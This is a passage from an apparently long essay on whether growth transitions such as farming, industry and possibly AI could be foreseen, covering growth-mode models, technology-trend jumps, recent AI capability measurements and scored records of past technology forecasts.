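Hanson checked the models by fitting them only to data before 1900. The four-term sum then predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and the CES model predicted 22-fold. It actually grew 37-fold. For 2000 to 2019, a 15-year doubling time implies that output would grow 2.4 times. With Hanson's published values, the CES formula gives about 2.7 times, because growth is still accelerating in that model. Output actually doubled, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Growth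 has therefore fallen short of both fits, and further short of the CES model, which Hanson preferred and used for his two-week forecast.

### A forecast from two transitions

In 2022 the forecaster Ege Erdil used Hanson's counts of doublings to estimate how long the industrial phase would last. He assumed that a phase has the same chance of ending in each doubling, however many it has already been through, and that this chance is unknown. Foraging ended after 8.9 doublings and farming after 7.5. Industry had lasted about 10 without ending, for a total of two endings in 26.4 doublings.

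Starting from a standard prior that favours no particular scale, these numbers give a simple formula for the probability that the industrial phase lasts at least x more doublings:

P = (26.4 / (26.4 + x))²

For x = 2, or about forty years at current growth, P is 86 per cent, so a new phase has a 14 per cent chance of arriving within that time. Erdil gave the median as about seven further doublings, or some 140 years, after rounding the chance of an ending to 10 per cent per doubling. The unrounded formula gives a median of about eleven doublings, or 220 years.

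Erdil also tried a Pareto distribution, which gives more weight to extremely long phases. The same method then produces a median of well over a hundred further doublings. He set this result aside because output probably can't double that often before it reaches physical limits. That is reasonable, but with only two data points, the choice of answer depends largely on an opinion about physical limits.

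Erdil then considered how much progress in AI should raise this estimate of 14 per cent. To reach even odds of a new phase within two doublings, the evidence would have to be about six times as likely if the phase is that close as if it isn't. He thought nothing in AI was nearly strong enough evidence. He was arguing against a well-known forecast that gave a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that sets off such a transition, by 2055. He still considered AI the most likely cause of the next phase. If one came within about a century, he gave AI a 65 per cent chance of being the cause and left the rest to technologies that nobody can see yet. He pointed out that industry was not growing especially fast in 1400, and few people would have picked it as the basis of the next economy.

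Erdil's most useful claim is that, in the two past cases, growth showed no sign of a coming switch until less than half a doubling time beforehand. This holds even with Hanson's longer dates for the farming transition. When the economy doubles every twenty years, that is less than ten years' warning, so ordinary growth today is very little evidence against a switch later this century. However, a rule drawn from two cases could easily fail in the third.

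Brian Holtz replied to Erdil that two events, the rise of farming and the rise of industry, could not support a theory. He thought that calling them phase shifts suggests that a simple law produced both and will produce more, whereas "epochs" or "periods" would leave open whether they have anything in common beyond their importance. Erdil agreed that his essay alone did not justify the term. He used it because of more detailed evidence, such as the long delay before fast growth reached China and India. He thought a new way of producing things that spreads from place to place would explain this delay better than one equation for the whole world. He also argued that any long-range forecast needs a model, and that assuming today's growth rate will last for ever is also a model, with a poor record.

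Holtz seems right about the word "phase". A physicist who knows the free energies of water and ice can calculate the freezing point before cooling the water. Economists have no such quantity for the transitions to farming and industry, so "phase" describes how those transitions looked afterwards and gives no reason to expect another. Erdil's reply does justify a more modest use of the past cases, as a rough base rate.

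### One curve or several

The alternative to a series of modes is a single accelerating curve on which farming and industry are just bumps. David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built the most careful version. His series starts in 10,000 BC, with 4 million people each producing 400 dollars' worth of goods, and ends in 2019. He let the growth rate vary with a power of output and estimated the exponent at about 0.55, so a tenfold rise in output raises the growth rate about three and a half times. This is hyperbolic growth, with weaker feedback than in von Foerster's formula.

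Roodman wanted a model in which accidents such as a plague or a run of inventions could affect later centuries. He borrowed the mathematics of random movement that economists use to price stock options. He fitted the model and ran 10,000 simulated histories from the same starting point. In some, output exploded thousands of years ago, and in others it stayed low long past the present. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these runs, which is a good fit. In runs that began from actual output in 2019, the median year in which output became infinite was 2047, give or take 16 years.

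Roodman took the infinity in his model as a sign that the human economy is unstable and might shoot up or crash. He does not expect infinite output, since the time real inventions take to spread is enough to rule it out. In another version of the model, growth uses up natural resources, and the explosion turns into a collapse.

Roodman also tested whether the industrial revolution was just a chance deviation from a single accelerating growth curve. He fitted the model to data up to 1700, ran it forward to 1820, and found that real output lay at the 95th percentile of the runs. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though each fit included the earlier growth. Three such results in a row would be unlikely if the single curve were right, so he concluded that the nineteenth century had broken with the past. The four data points since 1990 were all low, which means that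 recent growth has been slower and steadier than the curve would predict.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, went further and found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he thought a one-off transition explained this at least as well. He ran a regression on population figures up to 1700 to estimate the power of population to which the growth rate was proportional. A power of 0 would mean exponential growth, and a power of 1 would mean the simple hyperbola. His range ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which rules out the simple hyperbola but is consistent with both steady exponential growth and mild acceleration.

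Roodman replied that the main question is whether the power is above 0, not whether it is 1, because any power above 0 leads to infinity, even if it takes longer. His own estimate was close to the top of Garfinkel's range. He granted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, but thought this made an explosion no less likely, since a two-week doubling time could be followed within days by an even shorter one.

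A series of exponential growth modes is closer to a hyperbola than it looks. In Hanson's CES fit, output doubled 8.9 times under foraging, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times. Under farming, the figures were 7.6 and 7.2. On a simple hyperbola, the growth rate doubles each time output does, so the growth rate in Hanson's series rises only slightly less steeply with output. If the pattern continued, output would also reach infinity by a finite date. The next mode would take 16 weeks, with eight doublings at two weeks each. A mode 150 times faster would be over in 18 hours, and the one after that would take seven minutes. Infinitely many modes would fit into 17 weeks. Hanson considered such an endless series quite unreasonable and asked only whether there might be one more mode. The two pictures therefore differ on whether the growth rate held steady or slowly rose during the long stretches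 between transitions.

Researchers don't have good enough figures for those periods to settle the question. Hanson, Kremer and many other economists relied on an atlas of population history that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. McEvedy and Jones wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Many of their entries are little more than guesses. They often inferred a population from their impression of the local economy, so their figures are poor evidence of how economies grew. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 per cent, and uncertainty about the year 1 must be far greater.

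An argument from the discussion of Garfinkel's paper shows that whether growth seems to have sped up before the industrial revolution can depend on a guess about the population in the year 0. Suppose population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold in the ten thousand years before, far more than any estimate allows, so growth must have sped up before the industrial revolution. But if the figure for the year 0 is half the true figure, and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold increase. Usual estimates put the real increase at around fiftyfold, so growth may hardly have sped up.

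Newer evidence comes from radiocarbon dating, since a growing population leaves more remains that archaeologists can date. Garfinkel collected studies in which population surged in different regions after intensive farming began there. Roodman called this his favourite part of the paper and took it as support for growth in episodes. The evidence would be stronger if researchers defined intensive farming independently of the surge. Otherwise, they may be dating its start by the growth it is meant to explain. Garfinkel wasn't sure they had avoided this, and gave about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon record provides almost no evidence on the question.

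His own favourite alternative to a hyperbola was less tidy than Hanson's. Growth in each era may have been irregular and held below some ceiling by the way people lived. Foragers could not accumulate much property, and farmers depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy. The data can't rule this out either. They do support the conclusions that growth rose sharply in the nineteenth century, which favours a switch, and that it has not kept rising since, which counts against any simple curve that was supposed to reach infinity soon.

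### Jumps in single technologies

Technologies are easier to measure than ancient economies, and there are more of them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined 37 technological trends for sudden jumps. It extended each trend along a straight line or an exponential and calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each new development had delivered at once. It counted a jump as large if it equalled more than a century of progress and, in the researchers' judgement, was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. It found ten large jumps and five smaller ones equal to between ten and a hundred years of progress.

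One of the ten was the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858. Until then, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. The cable carried 98 words in 16 hours. The ship was still faster for a text of more than about 1,400 words, so the jump was only for short messages. The cable failed after about a month, and a working replacement, which counts as a second jump on the list, took another eight years.

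The *Great Eastern*, the steamship that laid the replacement, is also among the ten. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If the size of British warships was growing linearly or exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was some 400 years ahead of the trend. But warship size had been growing more like a hyperbola that would reach infinity in the late 1860s, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Whether something counts as a jump evidently depends on which growth curve people thought it was following. Ship size then stalled, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

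AI Impacts concluded that large jumps are more common than it had expected, though still not very common. Ten in 37 is not an estimate of how often they happen in technology in general, partly because the group followed up suggestions of where to look. Four of the ten also involve getting something across the Atlantic quickly. Planes improved gradually, but they couldn't be used for the crossing until they could fly the whole distance. When their range became long enough, years of improvement in speed showed up in the crossing record at once.

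Jumps tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a jump, although AI Impacts described this as a quick observation that needed checking. If this pattern holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress in the same technology, but a much weaker reason to expect faster growth of the whole economy. In his 2008 article, Hanson found that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and that no single technology had visibly affected it, despite computers, jet travel and much else. He attributed this to each technology being a small part of a very large system, in which improving one part brings diminishing returns to the rest.

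### Capabilities and output up to 2026

The same test can be applied to AI. If a new growth regime has begun, some measure of AI should have moved from one steady growth rate to a faster one, and output growth should eventually speed up too.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many AI tests into a single Capabilities Index. Its report *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data to September 2026, found a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024. One steady rate followed by another nearly twice as fast has the form of a regime switch. But a score of 160 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 80, so the factor of 1.9 can't be compared directly with Hanson's factor of 60 or more.

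METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, uses a more natural unit: the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Here a switch to a faster growth rate is harder to tell from steady acceleration, because both make the doubling time shorter when the starting date is later. Hanson and Roodman dispute the same question for growth over longer periods.

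In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent cut is about a third of a doubling, or a month's growth at the faster pace, so the correction doesn't remove the speed-up. A more serious problem is that METR is running out of long tasks. It considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current set, and the best models had reached that level by spring 2026. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months, using a stricter measure that requires success 80 per cent of the time. This suggests that 89 days may be somewhat too short.

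Economic output has shown no similar change. According to the International Monetary Fund, the world economy grew by a little over 3 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, a rate at which it would double in a little over twenty years. American labour productivity grew by roughly 2 to 3 per cent a year over the same period. This is faster than in the 2010s but has a precedent, since the figures that a reader put to Max More imply growth of 2.1 per cent a year from 1950 to 1985. Erdil suggested speaking of a new phase once sustained world growth exceeds about 10 per cent a year. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the pace of improvement in AI capabilities has roughly doubled since 2024, but none yet that the economy has entered a new growth regime.

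A new growth mode could already be growing inside the old one. Suppose some automated part of the economy makes up a thousandth of world output and doubles every year. It adds a tenth of a percentage point to world growth, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. If it keeps doubling, seven years later it is nearly a tenth of the economy and adds about nine percentage points. Hanson observed that something usually slows such a sector down long before then. Early growth figures can't show whether a sector will slow down or keep doubling.

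In 2022, Erdil judged that nothing in AI came close to justifying a median of two doublings. Four years later, the case against that view is much stronger. METR's measure rose from about three and a half minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview three years later. Erdil's estimate for the economy has barely been tested, because world output has gone through only about a fifth of a doubling since he made it. At his base rate of 10 per cent per doubling, the chance of a new phase beginning in that time was about 2 per cent.

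## How well earlier technological change was predicted

It is too early to score Erdil's forecast for the economy, but the target dates of many older forecasts have passed, and several groups of judges have counted how many came true. Their counts are the best evidence on whether, and in what respect, past technological change was unforeseeable. There is also a philosophical argument that some of it had to be unforeseeable, however good the forecaster.

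### Popper's argument and MacIntyre's wheel

Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) argues against thinkers who claimed to have found laws governing the course of history. As Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* summarizes the argument, the growth of knowledge influences history, and nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which Popper thought convincing in itself: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Mises Wire explains that anyone who could predict a piece of future knowledge would already have that knowledge.

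The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that predicting a radically new concept makes no sense, because nobody can state the prediction without already having the concept. He gave the example of two people in the Old Stone Age discussing the future. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody is going to invent it later.

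The argument seems sound for predictions that contain the discovery itself, but few predictions do. The man in the story could have predicted, without inventing anything, that within ten years somebody would find a way to move heavy loads without dragging them. He would have been right once the wheel was invented. In 1964 the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and photographs and to read passages from books. He knew what the device would do without knowing how to build one. Gordon Moore could forecast how fast the number of transistors on a chip would grow without knowing how engineers would fit them on.

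Popper's first step is also a matter of degree. *Historical Laws*, a 1959 review of his book, quotes him as claiming only that the growth of knowledge "strongly influenced" history. His conclusion is weaker where new knowledge matters less, and he accepted that economists could predict what would happen under given conditions. So his argument rules out predicting inventions in detail, but people might still be able to predict how fast a technology will improve or roughly how it will affect society. Only the record of past forecasts can show whether they can.

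### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities rate each forecast as "Bingo" (1), "Okay" (2), "Not Yet" (3), "Oops" (4) or "What?" (5). He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

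About 45 per cent of the forecasts passed. The test was strict, because a forecast rated "Okay" by seven judges and "Not Yet" by the eighth would average 2.125 and fail. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. The judges gave their worst ratings to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and inexpensive missile defence.

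Albright also divided the list into nine fields. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, and in no other field were more than 50 per cent right. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a later series of studies, which also found that forecasts about computers were more accurate than those in most other fields.

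The economist John Kay thought Kahn and Wiener had misjudged the pace of computing. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, observed that someone in 1966 who projected the historical pace of change in materials, transport, medicines and lifestyles would have expected far more than happened, as the Hudson Institute did. Only in electronics would they have expected too little. Kay's view is compatible with the pair's good score on computing, because Albright's method counts a forecast that something will happen by 2000 as a hit even if it happens in 1980 or goes much further than anybody expected. Forecasts that underestimate a fast-moving field therefore tend to score well.

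Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates in their list. This might mean that they expected at least 90 of the hundred innovations to arrive, or only that they thought most of them had a good chance. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, decided between these readings by using the book's second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which the two men would have bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range, five to one in favour, implies a probability of 83 per cent. If everything on the second list was less likely than everything on the first, they must have given each of the hundred more than 83 per cent. Muehlhauser considered them hugely overconfident on this reading, and somewhat overconfident even on the milder one.

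### Three science fiction writers

A study of famous forecasters may select people who became famous for being right. In 2022 Arb Research, a small research consultancy, tried to avoid this bias by scoring Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their fiction. It excluded the fiction and searched 475 files, about a third of their non-fiction writing and speech. It marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1, for something generally known at the time, to 5, for something no existing trend pointed to.

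Among predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead, Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35 per cent of the time. Asimov's successes are more impressive than Clarke's. Besides predicting the phone, he said in 1964 that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, with a manned expedition in preparation. His failures from the same year include ground vehicles that float a foot or two above the road. Clarke predicted in 1964 that within perhaps fifty years people would be able to contact their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. But in 1949 he had written that robot explorers would be all over Mars by about 1983.

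These hit rates are less exact than they look. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb Research generally assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The choice of writers may also reflect hindsight, since a novelist whose imagined future soon looked ridiculous would have had more trouble staying famous.

Some of Arb Research's scores are also open to dispute. In 1949, eight years before the first satellite, Heinlein wrote that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. Arb Research marked this wrong because the surrounding passage is about ordinary people retiring to the Moon. Heinlein also predicted that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb Research first marked this correct, apparently because of autopilots, then changed it to ambiguous after a reader objected that it was wrong.

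### Kurzweil's predictions under different judges

Judges have disagreed even more about Kurzweil's predictions. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes the world of 2009, 2019 and later years. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to rate 172 of the predictions for 2009 from "True" to "False". Nine volunteers he recruited himself chose true or weakly true in 42 per cent of their ratings, and a separate group recruited through a volunteering website did so in 30 per cent. Kurzweil himself judged 102 out of 108 predictions correct or, in another count, 127 out of 147.

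Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were less accurate. Armstrong split them into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers made about 3,100 ratings. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12 per cent were rated true, 12 per cent weakly true and 52 per cent plainly false, with the rest weakly false or undecided. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all about people meeting or touching one another through virtual reality, and rated them all false. The best-rated statement was that a human underclass would still be an issue.

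| Forecasts | Judges | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, 100 innovations by 2000 | Eight experts, for Albright | Average of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Asimov and Clarke, 30 or more years ahead | Arb Research | Correct | About half each |
| Heinlein, 30 or more years ahead | Arb Research | Correct | About 35% |
| Kurzweil, 172 predictions for 2009 | Nine volunteers | True or weakly true | 42% |
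| Kurzweil, predictions for 2009 | Website volunteers | True or weakly true | 30% |
| Kurzweil, 105 statements for 2019 | 34 volunteers | True or weakly true | 24% |
| Kurzweil, list of 147 | Kurzweil | Correct or nearly so | 86% |
| Kurzweil, the same list | Luu | Correct | 7% |

The last two rows show how much the accuracy figure depends on the judge. The programmer Dan Luu rechecked the list behind the 86 per cent claim and put the true figure at 7 per cent in *Futurist predictions*, an essay openly scornful of most futurists. The gap is too wide to come from small disagreements about borderline cases. Clearer forecasts would leave judges much less room for interpretation, but judges also have to make several choices unrelated to clarity.

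A forecaster's score depends partly on how the text is divided into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One assessor marked the first part false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored one out of two. If the sentence had counted as a single prediction, he would have scored zero. The effect grows with the number of parts. If a prediction has three independent parts, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right, all three will be right only 34 per cent of the time. A critic who required every part to be right gave Kurzweil 10 to 20 per cent on predictions where Armstrong had given him 50 per cent or more. The critic acknowledged that scoring each sentence separately would have raised the figure.

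Judges must also decide how to treat dates and obvious truths. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, the instructions for the second round, told volunteers to count "People will breath oxygen" as true. A prediction of a major pandemic "in 2018" would be false or weakly false, while one "around 2018" would be true or weakly true. These are sensible rules for measuring accuracy, but they reward forecasters who give approximate dates and stick to safe subjects. Scores also depend on the judge's leniency. Luu gave Steve Yegge, a software engineer, 4.5 out of 9 for predictions made in 2004, and said that he would have given the same predictions 7 or 8 under the looser standard people often apply to futurists.

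A high score may not mean much skill, either. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of the public bets he reports, according to Luu, mostly by taking the safe side against people with extravagant opinions. For example, he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 2020, and won by a month. His record is good evidence that he judges well which bets to accept, but someone using his method would hardly ever predict a large change until it was nearly certain.

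Armstrong considered even 30 per cent accuracy far better than chance for predictions as specific as Kurzweil's. That may be true, but nobody has worked out how likely a prediction about intelligent roads is to come true by chance. Many of the predictions also rely on faster computers, so they tend to be right or wrong together. A comparison with Kurzweil's contemporaries would be more useful, but nobody asked them the same questions in 1999.

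Some of Kurzweil's predictions failed mainly because he got the timing wrong. After 2019 had passed, a reader of Armstrong's first assessment remarked that speech recognition and translation software had become good enough to match Kurzweil's description only in the previous few years. Other predictions failed because he extrapolated incorrectly. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu found that it had been rising by about 0.3 years a year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, with no sign of speeding up.

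### How fast the error grows

Kurzweil's method was to extend trends, and someone extending a trend can work out roughly how wrong the result is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the cost of technologies. They took y, the logarithm of the cost, because a constant percentage fall in cost is then a straight line. They assumed that y changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock:

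y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the trend, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, and n(t) is that year's shock, with mean zero and standard deviation K. This is a random walk with drift, so shocks are permanent. If a shock raises the technology's cost one year, the cost in every later year is higher than it would have been.

A forecaster who doesn't know μ can average the last m yearly changes and extend the result τ years into the future. The forecast will be wrong for two reasons. First, τ new shocks will occur, and their variances add up to K²τ. Second, the estimated trend is slightly off. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and extending it for τ years multiplies the error by τ and the variance by τ². Adding the two gives

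expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The forecaster also has to estimate K, which multiplies this by (m − 1)/(m − 3), a correction that matters only when the record is short. The two parts are equal when τ = m. With ten years of data, new shocks cause more of the error in forecasts less than ten years ahead, and uncertainty about the trend causes more of it beyond that.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. From every possible date in the past, they used only the previous six years of costs to forecast up to twenty years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in total. The errors grew with the forecast horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks carry over, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They added a number θ for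 the strength of this effect, and θ = 0.63 gave a good match at nearly all horizons. They chose that value to fit the errors, but a single value could easily have failed to fit so many technologies and horizons.

Solar modules show what this means in practice. Their cost fell by about 10 per cent a year, with μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15, and there were 33 yearly changes to learn from. For a forecast twenty years ahead, the simple formula gives

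0.15² × (20 + 20²/33) = 0.0225 × 32.1 = 0.72

The square root, 0.85, is the standard deviation. Two standard deviations either way, which should cover the outcome 95 per cent of the time, is 1.7 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 5.5 in cost. The carry-over of shocks raises that factor to about 10. A solar module cost 82 cents per watt in 2013. The central forecast for 2033 is 11 cents, with a range from about 1 cent to $1.12. Even after 33 years of fairly steady progress, a careful forecaster could not quite rule out that modules would be more expensive in 2033 than in 2013.

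The same calculation for transistors, using Farmer and Lafond's values, gives a 22,000-fold fall in cost over twenty years, give or take a factor of 37. That factor is larger than the one for solar, but even the smallest fall in the range is almost 600-fold. Measured in time, the transistor forecast has the smaller error, because a factor of 37 is about seven years of progress for transistors, whereas a factor of 10 is about 23 years for solar modules.

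This may partly explain why forecasts about computers did so well. An application that needs computing to become a hundred times cheaper will almost certainly become possible within twenty years, and a forecaster can predict this without knowing how it will happen. Several plastics in the sample improved almost as steadily relative to how fast they improved, so steadiness alone can't explain the forecasts' success. But making a plastic seven times cheaper opens up far fewer new uses than making a transistor 22,000 times cheaper.

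All these errors probably look smaller than they should, because Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no clear improvement across their full records. One of those was nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the 1960s would not have known to leave it out, and for several decades experts' forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

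More information about a technology may not improve forecasts much. Engineers often use Wright's law, which relates cost to the total number of units produced, on the theory that manufacturers learn by doing. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from Wright's law with forecasts from the simple time trend. The two were usually wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

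### Vinge's date and recent forecasts about AI

Vinge also extended a trend in computer hardware, but he forecast a new kind of mind rather than a cost. His "thirty years" ended in 2023, and whether he was right depends on which of his sentences is judged. The summary of his 1993 essay says that people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", while the essay itself predicts that they would create it. That did not happen by 2023. GPT-4, one of the best models of that year, could manage tasks of only about three and a half minutes on METR's measure. The computers of 2023 were perhaps powerful enough and lacked only the right software, which would support the summary's claim, but nobody can test this until someone builds such a mind and finds out what it needs.

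The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the last thirty years. To avoid the same charge, Vinge gave 2005 as the earliest date and 2030 as the latest. The 2005 limit has held up. The 2030 limit can't be judged until the end of that year, but progress since 2023 has made it look considerably less foolish than it did in 2023.

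*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is much easier to check because it describes events almost month by month. They graded their forecasts for 2025 and found that AI had progressed at about 65 per cent of the pace they had expected, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. A development that the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three years if progress continued at 65 per cent of the expected pace, or two years and eight months at 75 per cent. This error is modest compared with those of the older forecasts. But the forecasters did the grading themselves, and it covers only the first few months of the scenario, before its more dramatic events.

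While one group of enthusiasts expected too much of AI, experts as a group have expected too little. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, set up a standing panel on AI because public arguments about it "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts" (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) reports that recent results on AI tests suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

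A simple extrapolation would also have been too low. At METR's average doubling time since 2019, the task length that GPT-4 managed in March 2023 would have grown to just under three hours by March 2026, far short of the 16 hours or more that the best model reached. A forecaster in 2023 would have extended an even slower trend, because that average includes some of the recent speed-up.

Better records should be available soon. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. The following edition marks each one as a hit, a partial or a miss, and gives a reason. The people who make the predictions also mark them, and they advise readers to be suspicious of the partials. The original wording remains available, so anyone who disagrees can mark the predictions again. The one-year horizon removes much of the ambiguity about dates,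 but it also excludes the long-range forecasts that made Kahn and Kurzweil interesting to read.

### Which changes people foresaw

Forecasters have often been right about what a technology would be able to do, particularly in computing and communication, but less accurate about when. If a technology has a measured record of improvement, they can also predict the pace of further improvement, with a calculable margin of error that becomes very wide after twenty years.

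Popper's argument does not rule out foreseeing a technology's effects, but in practice people have been worse at this than at foreseeing the technology itself. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions by Americans with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about technological change. People with general technical knowledge did slightly better at most, and specialists in the field did no better than anyone else. Luu concluded that expertise does help, based on the accurate predictions that Microsoft's executives made about the internet in the 1990s. But he chose those executives because he remembered them as good forecasters, whereas Wise compared experts and non-experts across a larger set.

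The effects of a technology are probably harder to predict than the technology itself, because they depend on what people want as well as on what engineers can do. Kay mentions automated grocery and department stores, which were technically feasible by 1998, but shoppers didn't want them, so an engineer in 1967 could have predicted every component correctly and still been wrong about the stores.

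The records of scored forecasts contain hardly anything on switches to a faster growth regime, the kind of change that matters most here. Farmer and Lafond's margins of error allow for breaks in a trend, because some of their 53 technologies had them, but all of those breaks happened within the industrial era. Growth figures showed little sign of the two known switches beforehand, and nobody left a forecast of either that can now be scored.

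## Whether earlier transitions could have been explained to the people before them

Nobody seems to have foreseen farming or industry, but people may still be able to understand a change they couldn't have foreseen. Vernor Vinge relied on this difference to set the Singularity apart from earlier inventions. In a 2012 interview with *Lightspeed*, he imagined using a time machine to bring Mark Twain into the twenty-first century. He thought Twain would understand our world within a day or two of having it explained, and would probably enjoy himself, whereas nobody could explain it to a goldfish.

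Vinge conceded that past inventions had unforeseeable consequences, but he thought all those consequences could be understood. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) argued that the Singularity would differ from farming and the industrial revolution because the most capable minds after it would be beyond ours. So he looked much further back for precedents. He chose the rise of humans among the other animals, a comparison he had already made in 1993, and the Cambrian explosion about half a billion years ago, when a great variety of complex life forms appeared over some millions of years.

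Twain is a rather easy test case. He had a telephone at home in the 1870s, lost a fortune on a typesetting machine, and in 1898 published a story about a "telelectroscope", which lets a man in prison watch daily life anywhere in the world over the telephone network. A forager from 20,000 years ago would be a harder case. The test also depends on what counts as understanding. Twain could learn in an afternoon what a smartphone does, and many people who own one know little more. Learning how its processor works would take him years, as it does engineers, and he might never know what it is like to have grown up with one.

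### A Singularity that ended in 1918

If a Singularity has already happened, people have come through one and understood it well enough to write its history. Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, argued that it has, that its usual name is the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, went through what people expect of a Singularity and ticked off every item:

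- Technology grew exponentially but so unpredictably that even geniuses failed to extrapolate it far.
- Human life changed in disorienting ways, including people's mentality and social organisation.
- Age-old limits of space and time disappeared.
- People embraced a fusion with machines.
- Vast, inhuman systems for processing information appeared, namely markets and bureaucracies.
- Those systems kept expanding and drew in more and more of the world.

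Shalizi called his idea that the Singularity is in our past a "semi-crank pet notion", but the economic historian Brad DeLong endorsed it. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, DeLong (2013) pointed out that before 1800 an economy worked much the same way at the end of a century as at the beginning. In the richest cities of his day, few people farmed, wove or dug, and those who did mostly controlled machines. He also stressed that this change had been uneven, with only about 5 per cent of the world's people living in countries with an average income above 40,000 dollars a year.

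Only the first item on Shalizi's list is directly about what people could know, and it concerns foresight. Markets and bureaucracies come closer to being impossible to understand. Shalizi thought even the word "purpose" too human for whatever makes them grow. But people can explain strange things, and much of economics and sociology is devoted to explaining these two. The list also leaves out Vinge's criterion for the Singularity, a mind greater than ours. Shalizi makes a good case that the industrial revolution was unforeseeable and disorienting, but not that it would have been impossible for a patient teacher to explain to a farmer in 1700.

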